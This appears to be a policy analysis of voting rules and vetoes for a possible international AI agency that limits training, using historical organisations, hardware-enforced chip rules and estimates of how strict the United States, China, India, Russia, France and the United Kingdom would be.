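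The lenient state can still use its veto, but doing so would leave it worse off. Russia and China were in this position in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without seeking Security Council authorisation, which they would have vetoed. A state that can act alone also needs less from an organisation, so it can hold out for better terms before joining. In the example, an agreement saves the strict state at most 1.5 points and gets it no more than it could impose alone. It would have little reason to join if the others could then bind it to a rule much weaker than 7. Having its own veto would remove that risk, but its rival's veto would worry it only if joining meant giving up the right to act alone.

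### What 266 founding treaties show

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They found rules for 266 of the 334 organisations that met their definition. For each, they recorded the original rule for ordinary policy decisions in its highest body and classified it by whether members had equal votes and whether one state could block a decision. About 45 per cent of the organisations used majority rule, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting.

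In their statistical model, working on international security raises the chance that an organisation chooses unanimity by 48 percentage points, and working on economic matters other than lending or commodities raises it by 36. The chance falls as the number of founding states rises. With other factors held fixed, an organisation founded by five states has about an even chance of choosing unanimity, one founded by 15 has about one chance in four, and one founded by more than 40 has almost none. Banks and funds are 76 percentage points more likely to weight their votes.

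An AI agency with power over training would resemble a security organisation, so the pattern suggests states would want unanimity. But weighted voting is 8 points more common when a great power is among the founders. Blake and Payton explain that great powers can credibly threaten to stay away and use that threat to get more votes than other states. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a state gains most from a veto that few others share.

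None of this shows that the voting rule led any state to join. The data cover only organisations that were founded and the states that joined them, so they cannot show who would have joined under another rule. If a great power stayed out of a body because it had no veto, the data record only a body founded without a great power, and if talks failed over voting, they record nothing. The "weighted" category also combines systems in which the largest member can block decisions alone with systems in which it cannot, and that distinction matters most here.

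A case that Blake and Payton mention comes closer to showing that a veto can cause a state to join. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of producers of aluminium ore. It wanted decisions to require unanimity, and the others agreed in order to secure its membership. But nobody knows whether Australia would have acted on its threat to stay out.

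### Intelsat

Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system, gave the United States a veto when it began in 1964. Its interim agreement gave 61 per cent of the votes to the American member, a company called Comsat. When the members could not agree unanimously, the most important decisions needed Comsat's votes and another 12.5 percentage points. The Europeans together had 30.5 points, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so Comsat needed some European support. After 60 days, however, Comsat needed only 8.5 more points for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches. New members could take no more than 17 per cent of the votes in total, which kept Comsat above half.

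American membership does not show that the veto brought the United States in, because the country was organising the satellite system, not deciding whether to accept an invitation. Forethought writes that the United States could have built a system unilaterally and gave up some control for the public relations benefits of an international body. The American technical lead may have produced both the organisation and the country's voting power. Voting weights also followed expected telephone traffic, so they may simply have reflected who would use and pay for the satellites.

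Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent. An important decision could now pass with two-thirds of the weighted votes, and the United States could still block that majority. But a decision could also pass if all but three members of the board supported it, whatever their weights. The United States therefore needed three allies to block a decision, yet it stayed in. Perhaps it had never needed the veto, or perhaps by then it would have lost too much by leaving a working satellite network. If the second explanation is right, a powerful state might accept a veto that expired after some years, by which time the agency would have proved useful to it.

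### The Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The United States refused to sign the 1982 convention that created it, and a 1994 agreement then rewrote the parts on mining. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, explains that decision-making had to change to make the regime more widely acceptable.

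The Authority's Council has 36 members. Four are large consumers of the minerals, four are large investors in seabed mining, and four are exporters. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. If members cannot reach consensus, most decisions on important matters need the support of two-thirds of the whole Council and cannot be opposed by a majority in any chamber. Three large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work* (Bräuninger, 2003) compared likely decisions between 1996 and 2002 under this rule and under ordinary voting, and found that the chambers made outcomes more stable.

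Forethought says the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority because it wanted weighted voting. The treaty texts make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. The 1994 agreement reserved one of the Council seats for mineral-consuming countries for the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. It also kept the requirement that the Council agree by consensus on mining regulations and rules for sharing the proceeds. Had it joined, the United States could have blocked these on its own.

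The American government signed the 1994 agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate, which has never voted on it. Ratification needs two-thirds of the votes, and in 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat it. UNCLOS Debate's *Voting in ISA already beset by corruption and vote dilution* collects objections to voting rights, but also to royalties that the Authority could redistribute to other countries and to control over American companies. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without the Authority.

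Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom did join after 1994. The new voting rule may have helped, but the same agreement dropped production limits and compulsory technology transfer, which these countries had also disliked.

### Admitting members in sequence

If a powerful state that wants lenient rules insists on a veto, the others could start without it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states that want deep cooperation should begin among themselves and admit others later. The resulting rules can be stricter than if all the states had negotiated from the start.

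The argument also works with vetoes. Suppose there is no rule yet, so the status quo is 0. If the lenient state, whose ideal rule is 2, is a founder, the strictest possible rule is 4. If states with ideals of 7 and 8 found the agency alone, they can adopt a rule of 7 and then admit the lenient state with a full veto. The lenient state can't weaken the rule because the founders can block any change. But it will join only if staying out is worse for it than a rule 5 points from its ideal, and its veto will matter as soon as the technology changes. For example, if better algorithms reduce the rule's effect from 7 to 5, the lenient state can stop the founders from restoring it to 7.

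The sequence is also hard to use for a training limit if the reluctant state has the strongest AI industry, because the limit would not cover the most dangerous training runs and would widen that state's lead.

Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader–Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) challenges the assumption behind the sequence. Gilligan shows that wide membership leads to shallow commitments only if all members must adopt the same policy. If each can promise a different amount, a reluctant state can promise little without weakening the others' commitments. Trade agreements work this way, since each country has its own list of tariffs. An AI agency could let members differ in how much they paid towards safety research or how many officials they trained. But letting them set different limits on training AI models would be of little use, because the risk to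 everyone would depend mainly on the loosest limit.

### Approval of rules built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers an agency that could enforce its own rules. The technology, which nobody has yet deployed for an international AI agreement, would use a secure processor on each AI chip to check what the chip was computing. The processor could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. The chip would accept new rules only if they carried the right cryptographic signatures.

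In their basic design, a small set of major states or blocs must all sign every update. They also consider requiring only *k* of *n* votes, but expect major states to demand the power to block. Without it, the others could write a rule that slowed down the chips or models that one country mainly used, or forced a leading country to share its technology. A state might accept this risk if it was unsure whether it would ever be the target.

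Maggi and Morelli's argument for unanimity loses its force here, because an outvoted state could not simply ignore the rule on chips it already had. It could leave only slowly, by producing chips without the secure processor. This makes majority rule workable, but it also makes being outvoted more dangerous, so better enforcement could lead powerful states to insist more strongly on a veto.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant signatory would decide how cautious the whole system was, and that agreement would take longer as signatories were added. They propose offering smaller states one joint signature, which would give them a stake without giving each one a veto.

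Each update would also expire, for example after three months, and chips without a valid update would lock. One signatory could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, a majority of signatories could be allowed to extend the existing rules. With three signatories, any one could block a new rule and any two could extend the old ones, though two could also threaten the third with a shutdown. If an extension needed only one signature, a state could publicly agree to tighter rules and secretly extend the old ones on its own chips. A fallback that still allowed small computations would reduce the harm to a state that lost a vote, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being limited to it indefinitely.

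### Less than a full veto

States can protect themselves in other ways, which differ in who can block a revision.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can block | Use for a training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full veto for a few | UN Security Council | Any of five permanent members | Attracts holders, but either rival can freeze the limit |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund, 85% for amendments | The United States, or a group with over 15% | Removes small states' vetoes |
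| Double majority | EU Council, 55% of governments with 65% of the population | At least four governments | Large states need allies |
| Opt-out | Civil aviation standards | Nobody, but a state can exempt itself | One exemption can defeat the limit |
| Veto on some subjects | ITER, a fusion energy project | Any member, on budgets and amendments among others | Leaves technical updates to a majority |

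With weighted votes, who has a veto depends on the threshold. Suppose votes were allocated by AI computing power, and the United States had 50 per cent and China 20. China could block a decision alone only if decisions needed more than 80 per cent of the vote. Any other group with 20 per cent could then block too. This rule would avoid giving dozens of small states a veto each, but the core, the set of policies that cannot be changed, would still include at least everything between the American and Chinese ideal points.

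O'Neill and Peleg (2000) describe a double-majority system called voting "by count and account". Members vote once as equals and once with weights based on money or another objective measure, and a proposal must win both votes. This protects small and large states from each other. Protecting small states may matter for compliance, because Blake and Payton expect states with few votes to have little reason to obey decisions they opposed.

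Posner and Sykes prefer quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total price is the square of the number bought, so two votes cost 4 units and ten cost 100. Because each further vote costs more than the last, a state that cares five times as much as another buys roughly five times as many votes. A state facing a ruinous rule could usually defeat it, but having to pay would keep it from doing this over minor matters. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon. Rich states could also buy more votes than poor states that cared as much.

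Limiting vetoes to certain subjects has the best support in theory. Maggi and Morelli find that when members are moderately patient, they should decide high-stakes issues by unanimity and technical ones by majority, since an outvoted state is tempted to defect only when the stakes are high. An AI agency might require unanimity to extend inspections to military sites and a majority to change how inspectors count chips. This division is hard to apply because a change that looks technical, such as recalculating a FLOP threshold, can determine whether a company may train its next model.

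Founders can also reduce the body's power instead of giving states a veto. Forethought reports that powerful states expected to be outvoted in the UN General Assembly and made sure its resolutions would not be binding. Western powers accepted equal votes in GATT partly because they could easily leave. Similarly, WAICO's members can outvote China but can impose little on it.

### When the offer is not enough

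The United States stayed out of the League of Nations even though it would have had a veto. The Covenant reserved it a permanent seat on the Council, which decided most questions unanimously, but the Senate rejected the treaty containing the Covenant in 1919 and again in 1920. Many opponents objected to Article 10, which committed members to preserve one another's territory against aggression. The United States could have vetoed the Council's advice on how to meet that commitment, but joining would still have bound it to the commitment.

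Under MIRI's draft treaty, the ban on large training runs and the duty to admit inspectors would bind the United States and China from the day they joined, before either had anything to veto. A government that wanted to build superintelligence first would gain nothing from the right to block amendments to a ban it already opposed.

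## How far apart states are on AI governance

Giving India a veto would not make an AI agency's rules harder to change if India's ideal point lay between those of the United States and China. Governments do not publish their ideal points, and they have reasons to misstate them in negotiations. Researchers therefore infer them from votes, policy documents, interviews or laws, all of which can be misleading.

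### United Nations votes

The best-known estimates use votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten set out the method in *Estimating dynamic state preferences from United Nations voting data* (2017), and Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, applies a version of it to votes up to 2025. Each country has a position *θ*, and each resolution has a weight *β* that reflects how strongly it divides countries. A country's support for a resolution is

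*Z* = *βθ* + *ε*

where *ε* is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1. The country votes yes if *Z* is above an upper cut-off, votes no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between.

Suppose *β* is −1 and the cut-offs are −1 and 0. A country at 2 then votes no 84 per cent of the time and yes 2 per cent. A country at −0.5 votes no 7 per cent of the time and yes 69 per cent. Researchers see only the votes, so they estimate the positions, weights and cut-offs that best fit the votes.

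The Assembly votes on many of the same texts every year, which keeps the scale consistent over time. If a country changes its vote on an unchanged text, it has probably changed its position. Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S.* (2026) reports that the United States switched 12 such votes in 2025, more than in any earlier year, while 104 countries switched none. A count of how often countries agree would have shown those countries agreeing less often with the United States, but not which side had changed its position.

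The Federal Reserve's *Fragmentation?* (2025) gives positions up to 2023 on a relative scale that sets the United States at 1 and China at −1.

| Country | 2023, all votes | 2021, all votes | 2021, economic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| France | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| India | −0.69 | −0.89 | −0.86 |
| Russia | −0.91 | −0.74 | −0.43 |
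| China | −1 | −1 | −1 |

These figures predate the American shift of 2025. The scale also seems to place countries that lie beyond China too close to the United States. Iran and Syria, two firm opponents of the United States, score −0.72 and −0.62 for 2023, about the same as India. Russia could therefore be slightly on either side of China, and absorption depends on which side it is on.

The scores in the 2023 column measure general alignment in the Assembly, where many of the votes that divide countries concern subjects such as Palestine, nuclear weapons and development. They do not measure views on AI limits, so they do not establish that the United Kingdom, France and India would all add no constraint to a council of the United States and China. Even limiting the votes to economic ones moves Russia from −0.74 to −0.43. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy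 years of United Nations voting*, suggest that specific issues may need their own ideal points.

The data also leave out most of what countries agree on. Only 95 of 342 draft resolutions went to a vote in 2024, according to American government figures reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Report Archives*. Coggins and Morse (2024) warn in *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated* that vote data therefore give too much weight to issues on which the United States is in the minority. And the scores capture little of how two governments deal with each other directly. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) finds them less suitable for tracking relations between the United States and China than a measure built from events between pairs of countries.

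Countries can also vote the same way for different reasons. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 128 to 50 for a resolution against an arms race in outer space. It called for verifiable arms control but also welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia, so a government could have voted no because of either provision. Chupilkin asked AI models to vote on thousands of past resolutions. Among the Security Council's permanent members, the method placed OpenAI's GPT-5 closest to Russia, while a simple agreement score placed it closest to China. Neither result means that GPT-5 shares those governments' aims.

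### Texts, experts and laws

Policy documents at least deal with AI. Slapin, whose work on treaty negotiations came up earlier, developed a program called Wordfish with Sven-Oliver Proksch to place political texts on a scale by counting words. The expected number of times that word *j* appears in document *i* is

exp(*α*<sub>i</sub> + *ψ*<sub>j</sub> + *β*<sub>j</sub>*θ*<sub>i</sub>)

where *α* allows for long documents, *ψ* for common words, *θ* is the document's position and *β* measures how sharply the word separates positions. Suppose "safety" appears 10 times in a document at 0 and has a *β* of 0.7. It should then appear about 20 times in a document of the same length at 1, and 5 times in one at −1.

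The United States and China published AI action plans three days apart in July 2025, which makes the plans suitable for comparison with Wordfish. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes the American plan's criticism of "burdensome regulations" and the Chinese plan's call for an "inclusive and fair" system. Wordfish would easily separate the two, but the gap it measures can reflect differences in vocabulary rather than policy. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that American documents will use the new name for AI from now on. A method based on word counts could then show a large shift in the American position when only the name had changed.

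Expert interviews come closest to the spatial model, because the experts place governments on the exact question under negotiation. In the European Union studies, experts put the most extreme positions on each disputed issue at 0 and 100 and placed the other governments and the status quo between them. The same method could work for a draft AI treaty. The main risk is that experts report what governments demand rather than what they want. A state with an ideal of 5 may ask for 8 to get a better bargain. The scale can also make a small dispute look large. If one state wanted a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and another wanted 10<sup>25</sup>, they would be placed at 0 and 100, just as they would if one wanted a total ban and the other wanted no limit.

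Laws and actions demand more of governments than statements do, but they are hard to code. An American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for government access to leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A researcher would code the United States as lenient based on the order alone, but as fairly strict based on the withdrawal.

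A government's domestic laws may understate the restrictions it would accept in an international AI agency. If it fears losing the AI race, it may refuse to restrict its own companies alone, yet accept the same restriction if it also binds its rival.

### Votes about AI

Recorded votes on AI avoid the problem of unrelated subjects, but there are few of them. The table also includes decisions that the General Assembly took by consensus.

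| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe AI and development | Consensus | None |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on capacity building | Consensus | None |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| December 2024 | AI in the military domain | 159–2–5 | Russia, North Korea |
| August 2025 | Creation of a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI | Consensus | None |
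| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons (committee vote) | 156–5–8 | United States, Russia and three others |
| February 2026 | Approval of the panel's 40 members | 117–2–2 | United States, Paraguay |

None of these votes concerned a limit on training. The reasons AP (2026) reports for the 117 to 2 vote, in which the United States looked most isolated, had little to do with how strict AI rules should be. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and complained about how the UN had chosen the panel. Ukraine abstained because one of the panel's 40 members was a Russian expert. The panel assesses evidence and cannot make rules, so a government could want tight limits on AI and still vote against the panel.

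If a researcher used this vote to measure how strict states are, Paraguay and the United States would tie as the most lenient, followed by Ukraine. The 72 members that did not vote would have no position.

Russia's votes on autonomous weapons may also partly reflect where it wants the subject discussed. Russia has long argued that it belongs in the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so Russia has a veto there that it lacks in the General Assembly.

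A yes vote can be just as hard to interpret. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes most international commitments on AI as soft law, which is not legally binding, and finds that states keep the decisive role in negotiating and carrying it out. China and Russia both voted for the panel, but doing so required little of them and gives almost no indication of whether they would let inspectors into a data centre.

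### Where the main states stand

These are separate questions, so each has its own axis. On the strictness axis, 0 means no limits on frontier AI (the most capable models) and 10 means a halt like the one in MIRI's draft. On the authority axis, 0 means a state would give an international body no say and 10 means it would obey binding decisions it had voted against. The placements below are judgements based mainly on statements and actions in 2026, and another reader of the same evidence could easily move most of them by two points.

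| State | Strictness | Authority | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1 | September speech, vote against the panel, Shenzhen talks |
| China | 4 | 6 | Founding of WAICO, Shenzhen talks |
| Russia | 2 | 3 | Membership of WAICO, votes on military AI |
| India | 3 | 4 | Veto at the WTO, little direct evidence on AI limits |
| France | 5 | 7 | Vote for the panel, calls for action on child safety |
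| United Kingdom | 6 | 7 | Calls for global principles and human control |

The American position on authority is the easiest to place. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also mocked warnings that AI would kill everyone and promised to encourage the technology. The evidence on strictness is more mixed. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests the government is willing to stop a release when it sees a danger itself, which is why the United States stands at 2 rather than 0.

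Trump's talks with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November are weak evidence that the United States would accept some limits on AI, but no evidence that it would let an agency set them. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

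China has asked for international rules much more consistently. CSIS says China took broadly the same line at the Bletchley summit in 2023, in later UN negotiations and at the Paris summit of February 2025. But China wants rules made by consensus, which would give it a veto, and CSIS suggests that it supports UN governance partly to weaken American leadership. WAICO cannot limit Chinese training runs, so China might score well below 6 on authority for a body that could. Its score of 4 on strictness is little more than a guess based on general statements about human control.

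The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told business leaders in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Borenstein. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records his call in November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. France also supports international cooperation, but President Emmanuel Macron spoke mainly about protecting children in September, and his remarks do not indicate whether France would support a limit on training. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and chose cooperation. If the European Union held a single seat, its position would depend on how France, Finland and the other member states decided their common vote.

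Russia and India are the hardest to place. Russia joined WAICO, but Natorski records that it opposed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics on sovereignty grounds. India's defence of consensus at the WTO shows that it values its veto, but this doesn't mean it rejects international authority. Neither state has said enough about frontier training to justify a confident score on strictness.

On these placements, the United States and China are 2 points apart on how strict the limits should be and 5 points apart on who should have authority over them. If the placements are right, the two countries would find it easier to agree on a limit they checked themselves than on a strong agency. MIRI's draft partly allows for this by having separate American and Chinese inspectors, but its ban on large training runs is far stricter than either country's placement.

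### Which new vetoes would matter

Taken at face value, the strictness scores put India between the United States and China, so it would be absorbed, meaning its veto would make no difference to a council that decided only the training limit. Russia would also be absorbed, because it scores the same as the United States. France and the United Kingdom would not be, because they are stricter than both existing members.

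However, the scores are too rough to treat as exact. The table gives the chance that each newcomer falls between the United States and China, assuming that each state's true ideal is equally likely to be anywhere within two points of its score and that the errors are independent. The last column shows the chances if a future government moved the United States from 2 to 5.

| New veto holder | Chance of absorption now | Chance with the United States at 5 |
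|---|---|---|
| India | 48% | 26% |
| Russia | 42% | 13% |
| France | 27% | 36% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 26% |

India is the most likely of the three states to be absorbed today, but its chance is only about even. With no information about any of them, the chance would be one in three, so the evidence on India adds surprisingly little. Reducing the margin of error from two points to one would raise India's chance to 75 per cent. The British result is firmer, since the United Kingdom stays outside the core seven times out of eight even with a two-point margin.

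A newcomer outside the core would not affect every decision. There is no international training limit today, so a first limit could go only as far as the member closest to that status quo would accept, and that member is probably the United States. If so, a British or French veto would not prevent a first limit, and an Indian veto probably would not either. Russia is the newcomer most likely to force a weaker limit than the United States would accept, though on these placements it is as likely to be stricter than the United States as more lenient.

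If the council also decided how much power inspectors had, the authority axis would count too, and exact absorption would become very unlikely. India lies about 0.2 points from the line between the United States and China, and Russia about 0.7, so their vetoes would probably make rules only slightly harder to change. France lies about 1.4 points from the line and the United Kingdom about 2.2. These distances are smaller than or close to the margin of error, so the ranking is only rough.

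The last column of the table matters because the American position has changed often. According to CSIS, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and led a UN resolution on AI in 2024. By September 2025 it was the only country to oppose the new UN dialogue in the Security Council. The United States has also changed its votes in the General Assembly, where Good Authority counts seven that Trump switched in 2018 and 2019, five of which the Biden administration reversed in 2021.

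Public opinion would allow another reversal, although it is not evidence that one will happen. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about ways to govern AI. Overall, they most favoured a combination of safety, government authority and international cooperation. They least favoured putting innovation first and leaving control to companies within each country, which the study describes as close to the current American approach. Chinese respondents preferred control by their national government, so the Chinese public may be less keen on international authority than China's leaders say they are.

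A change in the US position would alter the effect of other countries' vetoes because the United States is at one end of the core. Suppose the United States is at 2 and China is at 4 when the council admits India, whose ideal is 3, and the council later sets the training limit at 3. If an American government that takes office in 2029 wants 5, both it and China would prefer a tighter limit of 4 to the existing 3, but India would veto the change.
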